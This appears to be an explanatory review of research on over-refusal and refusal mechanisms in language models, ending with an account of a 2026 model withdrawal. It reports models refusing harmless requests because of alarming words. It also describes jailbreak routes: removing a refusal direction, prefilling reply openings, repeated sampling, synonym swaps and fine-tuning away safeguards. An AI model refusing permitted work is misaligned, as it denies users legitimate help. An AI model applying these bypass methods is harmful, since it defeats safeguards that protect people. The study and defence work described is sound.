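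Llama 2 often refused questions even when it had interpreted them correctly. With its original instructions, it refused outright 24 of the 25 prompts that put an alarming word in a safe context. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it could not give such advice, "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had evidently identified the context. It was also ten times the size of the Mistral model and generally more capable, yet it refused far more harmless prompts, so better comprehension did not by itself prevent over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but they could not check because Meta had not published the training data.

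XSTest soon became too easy, and by 2024 Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its harmless prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore automated the writing of harder ones for *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and then rewrite each prompt as five harmless ones that models were likely to refuse. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were harmless, and about 80,000 passed. The researchers also made a hard subset, Hard-1K, from prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused.

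Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the prompts in the hard subset, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%. Llama 2 70B refused 96%, and Llama 3.1 70B refused only 3%. Users would have seen far lower rates in practice, because the researchers picked these prompts for being refused. Still, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set.

Some of the improvement came from lower caution rather than better judgment. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57% of the hard prompts and the January 2024 version refused 13%, but the later version refused only 62% of a separate set of harmful prompts. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. One would expect this if the models differed much more in how readily they refused than in how well they told harmful prompts from harmless ones.

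Some of the refusals counted as errors in the hard subset may have been correct. Cui and colleagues estimated that up to 1.8% of the prompts their judges passed were in fact harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,400 prompts, more than the 1,319 in the hard subset. The harmful prompts are probably concentrated in the hard subset, because models are especially likely to refuse them.

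### Over-refusal in 2026

Anthropic's recent models refuse few harmless requests in the company's own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, says the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. By contrast, in June Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also refused more harmless ones.

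In Anthropic's test of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests. RefusalBench, a public leaderboard run by appliedscientific, lists the same model as refusing 33% of its harmless prompts. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the rate depends on how closely the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. RefusalBench lists rates of 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3% for Grok 4.20 and zero for GLM-5. Both Claude models also refused all of its dual-use prompts, which could serve good or bad ends, while Gemini refused 17% of them.

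According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions it gave Claude Fable 5. Separate classifiers around the model caused these refusals, not its refusal training. Counting them with the model's own refusals will give a wrong estimate of how the model responds to wording.

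Small open models can still refuse many harmless requests. *Which Words a Model Fears*, a study of the words that trigger such refusals, found that Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the OR-Bench hard subset.

### Adding or replacing one word

Over-refusal benchmarks show that models refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but they don't measure how much any one word contributes. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Northeastern University, November 2026) measured this on eight open models from four families. It sampled ten replies to each prompt and used another language model to judge whether each reply contained a refusal.

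One experiment added a single alarming word, unrelated to the request, to harmful prompts that the models sometimes answered. Another replaced one influential word with a neutral synonym in harmless prompts that a model had refused. The table gives the smallest and largest change among the eight models, in percentage points.

| Change | Requests | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated alarming word added at the end | Harmful, sometimes answered | Up 10 to 49 |
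| Influential word replaced with a neutral synonym | Harmless, usually refused | Down 3 to 28 |
| The same, counting only swaps that two judge models accepted | Harmless, usually refused | Down 2 to 16 |
| Unimportant word replaced with a synonym | Harmless, usually refused | 2 at most |
| Influential word replaced with a neutral synonym | Harmful, usually refused | Down 8 to 23 |
| The same, counting only swaps that two judge models accepted | Harmful, usually refused | Down 1 to 10 |

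The added word had its smallest effect on the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and its largest on the largest, Qwen3.5-27B, so more capable models in this range were not less sensitive to stray words. The word also raised refusals when a model could identify it as out of place. In a separate chat, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B which word someone had inserted by accident. On the prompts where it reliably named the right one, adding the word at the end still raised its refusals by 33 points.

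This doesn't prove that the models react to words regardless of meaning. In a related test, the researchers added highly alarming words to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words, and in 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A person might also wonder what the writer wanted if a gardening question were followed by the name of a sexual crime. Adding a word isn't a fair rewording because it can change what a request reveals about the asker's purpose.

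Synonyms are a better test if they preserve the meaning, but many of these didn't. Two models judged whether each swap kept the request the same. In harmless prompts, GPT-6 Luna accepted only 61% of the swaps and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79%. When the researchers counted only the swaps that both accepted, the largest effect fell from 28 points to 16. Wording still has a real effect, but the 28-point figure includes changes in meaning. No people checked the swaps, and the two models disagreed on a fifth of them.

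For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, the researchers found no neutral word that kept the meaning, because the influential word named the harm. When they could replace the word, the models refused less often, but the share of replies that another model rated harmful rose by at most 4 percentage points. An experiment that only counts refusals will therefore exaggerate what an evader gains from a new word, since avoiding a refusal was evidently much easier than getting dangerous help.

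### One direction for many words

The researchers then looked for a common cause inside the models. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each pairing an alarming word with a neutral one of the same length, such as "bomb" with "garden". They added both words of every pair to every prompt in turn and recorded the activations just before the reply began. For each prompt and pair they calculated

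*Shift* = (activations with the alarming word) − (activations with the neutral word)

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including most of the effect of the prompt itself and of having a stray word at the end. It leaves 2,304 shifts (96 × 24), and the researchers split each into four parts:

*Shift* = (average of all shifts) + (deviation due to the prompt) + (deviation due to the word) + (remainder)

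The first part, which the researchers call the shared direction, is the same for every prompt and word. In Qwen3.5-4B it made up 30% of the shifts' squared length, while the differences between words made up 15%. Most of the alarming words therefore moved the model's activations in much the same way.

Any set of shifts has an average, so the researchers tested whether this one reflected a consistent pattern. They recalculated it from some of the prompts and words and tested it on the others. The shifts in those others pointed the same way in 95% of cases, and larger shifts went with larger increases in refusal. Adding the direction to the model's activations on ordinary prompts raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, depending on the model. Subtracting it on prompts with a stray alarming word removed 41% to 92% of the increase caused by the word. Random changes of the same size moved refusals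 by at most 2 points. The direction is therefore one cause of refusal in these models, though not the only one.

### Ranking 71,583 words

The researchers could use the direction to score any word without generating replies. They added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused and measured how far, on average, the activations moved along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest. The lowest-scoring words made refusals less likely.

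The ranking predicted refusals on new prompts. The researchers chose 40 words from across the ranking and added them to prompts that the model refused about half the time. Words from the top 1% raised refusals by 37 points on average, and words from the bottom 1% lowered them by 17. For the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the gap between top and bottom words ranged from 32 to 71 points.

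Words chosen by guesswork did much worse. The researchers had picked 24 words, of six types, that they expected to reassure a model. Some suggested an educational, professional or fictional purpose. None of the six types lowered refusals. TikTok creators had similar trouble working out which words their platform penalized. However, the experiment tested single words, so it provides little evidence about requests with a full fictional or professional story around them.

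A word's position in the ranking depended heavily on the prompts used to measure it, so the ranking should not be treated as a hidden list of banned words. When the researchers repeated the scan with harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B readily answered, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.32 with the old one, and "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. The eight models also differed, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all of them. A word's score was also a poor predictor of how much replacing it with a particular synonym would reduce refusals.

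XSTest gives the clearest evidence that the direction is sensitive to context. "Kill" was the most influential word in both its harmless and its harmful prompts, so a keyword filter would have treated the two groups alike. Given a random prompt from each group, the direction would still put them in the right order at least 94% of the time.

### Harmful requests without trigger words

Models can refuse harmful requests that contain no alarming words, which suggests that refusals don't depend mainly on vocabulary. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) sorted harmful and harmless prompts by whether they contained trigger words. A keyword filter listing those words would have let through every harmful prompt that lacked them, but Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of the harmful prompts with or without them. SmolLM2, which refuses less often, refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger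 words and 59% of those without.

The two refusal rates of 100% can't show that the words had no effect. Because of a ceiling effect, a word could strengthen a model's tendency to refuse without changing the count if the model already refuses everything. SmolLM2's refusal rate had room to vary, and the words may have made a small difference there. But if its groups had 120 prompts each, as Qwen's did, a gap of seven percentage points could easily be chance.

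The harmful prompts with trigger words also made different requests from those without, though all came from one collection. The comparison of harmless prompts is weaker still, because the alarming-sounding ones came from XSTest and the plain ones from a general set of instructions. A model might refuse more of the XSTest prompts because of their style or subject.

### How harmless phrases become cues

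Xue and colleagues propose that models learn to refuse harmless requests because the harmful requests they are trained on usually contain harmless parts. One of their examples asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Making a video is harmless, and so is the phrase "Can you help me", but training pairs the whole request with a refusal. The model can then learn to associate these harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers, with refusing.

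The main evidence is that a Llama 3 model began refusing the harmless remnants of its training requests, and refused them less as the wording moved further from the original. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 with another training method, in which each example reply begins as if to comply and then refuses. Refusals rose from 22% to 67% for the remnants and from 3% to 32% for the most heavily rewritten versions.

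They also compared activations and found that, among ordinary chat requests, those that Llama 2 refused after training were closer to the refusal triggers than those it answered. Activations reflect a request's subject as well as its words, so a trigger needn't be a particular word. A model could become more likely to refuse any request about getting documents out of an office. Replacing single words would do little to reveal this tendency, because it would depend on the request's subject rather than on its vocabulary or on recognition of harm.

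The theory doesn't explain all the over-refusal in these experiments. After training on refusals and generic harmless examples, the Llama 3 model refused 99% of harmless database questions. Xue and colleagues suggest that it did so because database terms such as "drop", "inject" and "execute" sound dangerous. But the model refused nearly as many school mathematics problems, which contain no such terms, so it was probably refusing many requests indiscriminately.

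Reinforcement learning caused a narrower problem. Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model with a reward for safe replies instead of example refusals, again alongside generic harmless examples. The resulting model refused none of the mathematics problems and 2% of the database questions, but 98% of the OR-Bench hard subset, up from 17% before training. A model trained this way can therefore seem normal in everyday use and still refuse almost any harmless request that sounds dangerous. This is probably closer to what happens in commercial models, whose developers also use reinforcement learning.

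### Blatant requests and borderline ones

The results for single words and for harmful requests without trigger words come from different kinds of prompts, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The Northeastern researchers mostly used prompts that a model might either refuse or answer, or harmless ones chosen for being hard. The harmful prompts in the trigger-word test were so blatant that one model refused them all.

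A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a request gets a score *s*, which is higher for more harmful meanings and more alarming words, and the chance of refusal is

*Chance of refusal* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose also that an alarming word adds 1 to the score. A blatantly harmful request scores 5 with the word and 4 without it, so removing the word lowers the chance of refusal from 99.3% to 98.2%. A borderline request scores 0.5 with the word and −0.5 without it, so removing the word lowers the chance from 62% to 38%. The word has the same weight in both cases, but removing it lowers the chance of refusal by about 1 percentage point in the first and 24 in the second. In a benchmark of 95 blatant requests and 5 borderline ones, removing the word from all of them would lower the refusal rate by only about 2 percentage points.

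In the four-cell test, a model can therefore show a large meaning effect on average and still show a large word effect on borderline requests, where a single word often decides whether the model refuses.

An experiment on Qwen3.5-4B fits this account. The researchers pushed the model's activations against the alarming-word direction by three times the average shift. Refusals of the OR-Bench hard subset fell 21.5 points from 88.6%, while refusals of plainly harmful prompts fell only 4.1 points from 98.6%. The swaps in harmful prompts fit less well, since replacing one word with a synonym lowered refusals by up to 23 points. This is probably partly because the replaced word often named the harm, so the new request was milder. Among the swaps that both judges accepted, the largest drop was 10 points.

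Borderline cases matter more than their share of a benchmark suggests. Nurses and security engineers ask harmless questions in alarming language every day, so they will get more refusals than the average user. An evader whose blatant request is refused can also try one nearer the border, where a change of wording has more effect, although the answer may be less useful for causing harm.

How far this applies to the leading commercial models is uncertain. All eight models in the word experiments were open, the largest had 27 billion parameters (the weights adjusted during training), and every prompt was in English. Xue and colleagues used older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many of the leading models also reason before they reply, which may help them interpret an alarming word in context. The Northeastern researchers had switched reasoning off in the Qwen models.

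The synonym test needs only a model's replies, so outsiders could also run it on commercial systems. The closest published result is Anthropic's rewording test of Claude Opus 4.6, which is strong evidence that the model's refusals don't depend on blatant wording in most cases. But the model failed on 0.82% of the 70,000 harmful requests, or about 570, and we can't tell from the average how many of those it would have refused if one word had been changed.

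## What happens inside a model between recognising harm and refusing

A model that answers a disguised harmful request may have missed the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. The reply can look the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell them apart by counting refusals. With open models, they can also examine the calculations behind the reply, and several groups have found that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate.

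### Directions and steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The activations that each layer produces for a token work like coordinates, so each prompt is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Prompts that have something in common tend to lie close together. A direction, such as the alarming-word direction in the Northeastern experiments, leads from one group of points to another.

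Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

*Refusal direction* = (average activations on harmful instructions) − (average activations on harmless instructions)

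Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations or removing it from them. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with harmful instructions averaging (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 0). Adding it to a harmless instruction at (1, 3) moves that instruction to (5, 3), among the harmful ones. Removing the direction sets the first number to zero for every instruction, so later layers can't use that number to tell the groups apart.

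Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction made models answer harmful instructions they normally refused, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The effect appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Later work found that a single direction doesn't fully account for refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of tasks that a model can't do, and found a different direction for each. But steering along any of them had much the same effect, reducing wrong answers and increasing over-refusal.

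These experiments also leave open what the direction represents. The model refuses the harmful instructions, so the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless instructions mixes harmfulness with refusal.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying requests that models wrongly accepted or refused. The activations for a harmful request that the model accepts should lie near those for other harmful requests if they reflect harm, and near those for other accepted requests if they reflect refusal.

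Both patterns occurred, at different places in the prompt. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the turn. Requests grouped by whether they were harmful at the last token of the user's text. At the last formatting token, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers took a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

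Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To see whether the two worked differently, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. When the request was about baking a cake, a model normally answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

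The result for the refusal direction is weaker than it looks. "No" is the correct answer for a cake, but it is also a typical refusal word, so a direction that only made refusal words more likely would leave the answer unchanged whatever the model had judged. An example in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides fits this reading. When they added the refusal direction to a question about making a bomb, the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No", which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues agreed in an online reply to a reader that the direction may elicit refusal words and not represent a decision to decline. The harm direction doesn't have this problem in the cake example, because it produced the opposite of a refusal word.

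Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the steering test with mixed results. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It initially reversed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but none when the test controlled for the size of the change.

Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by whether its activations lie closer to the harmful group or the harmless one. On most kinds of jailbreak, it did about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a safeguard classifier (a separate model that checks a language model's inputs or outputs). Its advantage was especially large on requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, where it classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harm signal,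 so the detector kept working. However, these tests used fixed prompts, and an evader who could see the detector's verdicts might do better.

### How far the harm signal follows meaning

Calling something a harm direction assumes that harm is what separates the two groups of prompts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations instead of its text. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but they often failed on unfamiliar collections. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B recognised less than 1% of the harmful prompts in two new sets.

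The researchers then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly, so the earlier errors were largely due to phrasing. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. On familiar collections, naive Bayes, the method behind the early statistical spam filters, usually exceeded 95% accuracy using only words and short phrases.

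This is a serious problem for detectors that read activations, but it doesn't show that models fail to represent harm. Collections of harmful prompts differ from everyday instructions in style as well as harm, so a poorly trained probe can learn the style even if the model also represents the harm. Zhao and colleagues have somewhat better evidence because they included requests that models had misjudged. But they also found that harm directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do, so a detector built from a narrow set of examples will probably miss other types. In *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025), probes trained on 55 categories of harm fell from 90% accuracy to 65% on unfamiliar data, which was still better than most of Wang and colleagues' probes.

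### The first few words of the reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and 96.1% of its replies started with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening cut harmful answers from the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1%.

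The base models behaved more safely because a refusal usually continues as a refusal in ordinary text. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few words. To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat versions at every token of a set of harmful answers, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*Difference at a token* = sum over possible next tokens of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

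Here *p* is the probability that the chat version gives to a next token, and *q* is the base version's probability for the same token. The result is zero if the two versions make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer had started, the chat version continued it much as the base version would. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

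This shallow training also makes repeated attempts more dangerous. Suppose 2% of a model's replies to a harmful request start without a refusal, and all of those replies comply. A single attempt then has a 2% chance of success, but 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People don't naturally write a reply that begins to help with something harmful and then refuses. Reinforcement learning seldom supplies such examples either, because it scores the model's own replies, which rarely begin harmfully once the model has learned to open with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that if early training steps barely change the later tokens, the following steps won't change them much either.

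Qi and colleagues' remedy was to add training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This changed the model's predictions further into the reply and often made it more resistant to common attacks. They also proposed limiting how far later fine-tuning can alter the model's predictions for the first few tokens, where fine-tuning does the most damage. Without that limit, six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

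Researchers still find shallow training in 2026. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that introduces examples in stages. The staged method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) describes current safety training as shallow.

Some companies have removed one way to exploit the weakness. In 2024 Anthropic let users write the beginning of Claude's reply, but according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow this. The restriction protects the models even if their training is no deeper than before.

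### Three meanings of "surface-level"

Researchers call refusals "surface-level" or "shallow" for different reasons, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. A refusal may depend on the words of the request, as in the synonym experiments. It may depend on the opening words of the reply, as Qi and colleagues found. Safety training may also cover fewer languages and formats than the model can handle, which Wei and colleagues described in 2023 as mismatched generalization.

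A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others. The chat version of Llama 2 almost never gave harmful answers to Qi and colleagues' plain requests, but it often continued a harmful answer that someone else had started. Rewording the requests would not have revealed this weakness.

Researchers are still studying gaps in coverage in 2026. *Minionese* (2026) is a multilingual safety benchmark, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) links refusals to the answer format a model must use.

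### One network as reader and filter

A platform's filter is usually worse than human readers at interpreting disguised messages, and evaders exploit that difference. In a chatbot, the same network interprets the request and determines whether to refuse it, which ought to remove the difference.

But a network can compute information without using it to decide whether to refuse, so a jailbreak may succeed even when the model has fully understood the request. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak.

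| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewriting the request in other terms | Suppressed | Present | Both strong |
| Hiding the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weak |

With role-play, the model detected the harm and answered anyway. With rewritten requests, the harm signal appeared only as the model produced the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues argue that by then it was too late for the model to refuse. This fits the finding that safety training has little effect after the first few words of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model's harm signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer continues.

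The rewritten requests are harder to explain in one respect, because the model complied with them despite a strong refusal signal.

Reblitz-Richardson investigated what information refusal uses by comparing published versions of OLMo-3 7B from different stages of its training. The model learned to represent moral content during its initial training on text, but its refusal direction came mostly from later training and had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory report, likewise found that harm directions from later training stages steered the finished model much better than those from late in initial training, which had a modest effect.

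Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 pairs of similar requests that called for different moral judgments, and swapped parts of OLMo's activations between the requests in each pair. Swapping the part that represents moral content produced 66% of a full swap's effect on the model's moral judgments, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Most of that 24% came from a narrow harm signal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on only a small part of its representation of moral content, although with so few pairs the difference between 66% and 24% was not statistically clear.

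In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the same kind of swap produced 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, so its refusals drew broadly on moral content. How much understanding goes into a refusal apparently varies by model, and may therefore depend on how developers train it.

### Training on explanations instead of apologies

Kim and Kim connect two of the meanings of "surface-level" by arguing that a stock opening encourages a model to link refusal with particular words in the request. Their models refused fewer harmless prompts after training on explanations without apologies. When they moved the apology from the beginning of the training refusals to the end, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60% of XSTest's harmless prompts instead of 39%. Adding even a neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", to every explanation cut the figure from 71% to 44%. The figure was highest, at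 80%, when the explanations named the specific danger.

To test the link with words directly, they chose five alarming keywords and trained five versions of the model, one for each keyword, on the same 256 harmful requests. The training replies contained an apology only if the request contained that version's keyword, as about 51 did. The other replies only gave reasons. They then tested every version on 50 harmless questions per keyword.

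| Keyword in the harmless question | Answered, no apologies in training | Answered, apologies tied to this keyword | Answered, apologies tied to another keyword (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 66% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 89% |

Each version answered fewer questions containing its own keyword than the versions trained on other keywords did, by about 11 percentage points on average. The harmful requests were the same in every version, so this is strong evidence that the form of a refusal can teach a model to react to a word. The result for "money" is less clear. All five versions answered fewer questions about money, so only 6 points of the 24-point drop, or three of the 50 questions, can be due to tying the apology to that word.

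Removing apologies corrected refusals that a request's wording had wrongly triggered, but it did little to prevent jailbreaks. On four benchmarks, harmful requests succeeded 20% of the time on average with explanations alone and 21% with both explanations and apologies.

### Tying the harm signal to refusal

HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues developed, tries to make the harm and refusal signals appear together. It fine-tunes a model with an extra loss for each harmful request:

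*Loss* = max(0, *m* − harm signal) + max(0, *m* − refusal signal)

The loss is zero only if both signals reach the target *m* for harmful requests and neither is positive for harmless ones. HARC applies these conditions at the end of the prompt and again over the first 32 tokens of the reply, to catch harm that the model detects only as it answers. Another part of the loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

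The researchers compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and with RepBend, an earlier method that changes activations more broadly.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded (average of four kinds) | Code jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43% | 35% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 16% | 46% | 24% |
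| Llama 3.1 8B | RepBend | 8% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9% | 29% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 63% | 42% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 26% | 51% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RepBend | 2% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13% | 34% | 3% |

RepBend stopped slightly more jailbreaks, but mostly by refusing nearly everything. HARC reduced both jailbreaks and over-refusal on XSTest, which suggests that the models had information about harm that they were not using well. On a second benchmark, over-refusal fell from 9% to 4% for the Qwen model but rose from 7% to 8% for the Llama model. HARC also worked on Llama 3.1 70B, where three of the four kinds of jailbreak succeeded less than 1% of the time.

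Requests hidden in code remained the hardest to stop, still succeeding 24% of the time on the 70B model, down from 69%. HARC strengthens signals that a model already has, and these requests produced hardly any. Wang and colleagues' results also raise the concern that the harm signal HARC strengthens may partly reflect phrasing, because HARC extracts its directions by comparing a standard set of harmful prompts with ordinary chat requests.

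Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC. Someone with access to a model's weights could undo HARC by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. This matters most for open models, since users of a commercial chatbot normally can't change its weights.

### Reasoning from policy and judging the answer

OpenAI has tried to make refusal depend on more of what a model understands by having the model reason about the request. It trained o1 and o3 on written policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI has used since GPT-5, builds on this by rewarding helpfulness and safety together. The model learns to choose whether to answer fully, give general guidance without operational details, or refuse and suggest alternatives.

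Judging the answer should make wording less important, because rewording a question doesn't change the dangerous details needed to answer it. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the pyrotechnic question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 declined to give figures and offered general safety guidance. The user's purpose still matters, because OpenAI's policy calls for refusing even general information to someone who states a clear intention to cause harm.

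Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version gave safer answers to questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other version on plainly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were also less severe. This is good evidence about ordinary use, but weaker evidence about people who keep revising a request until it works.

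Independent researchers have tested related methods on open models, with less encouraging results. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behavior from their base versions. On many prompts where they failed, more than half of eight sampled replies were safe, so the failures were partly a matter of chance. Successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks when the researchers chose the reply whose activations least resembled those of the base model.

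Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether written reasoning changes a model's decision to refuse. They trained a probe on the activations of four open reasoning models at the first token of their reasoning, before the models had written anything about the request. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it later answered, the probe identified the refused one 84% to 95% of the time. Many of these early decisions were wrong, and reasoning seldom corrected them. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Where the text appeared to switch between refusing and answering, 71% to 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the reply.

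Turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three of the four models became more likely to comply with both, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Extra safety training also mostly improved responses to one kind of request while worsening responses to the other. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with a difficult set of harmful prompts from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 45%.

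Reasoning can still affect the decision if its content is different enough. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning in favour of refusing into GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused all seven harmless requests in the test. With reasoning against refusing, it complied with six of ten harmful requests that it had always refused before. The samples are small, but they suggest that the reasoning of the models in Ri and colleagues' study seldom challenged the initial decision, which would explain why those models rarely changed it. Those models were all open and moderate in size. Larger commercial models may make better use of their reasoning, but outside researchers can't run the same test on them without access to their activations.

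## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In a dispute with Anthropic in June 2026, the US government forced the company to withdraw its language model Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The model had refused a request to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to a similar request to fix it. Officials treated this as a dangerous jailbreak, but many security experts thought the model was right to fix the code.

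### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The same day it gave a small number of vetted organizations Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that separate classifiers would detect requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic warned that ruling out such jailbreaks was probably impossible.

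Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the method to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

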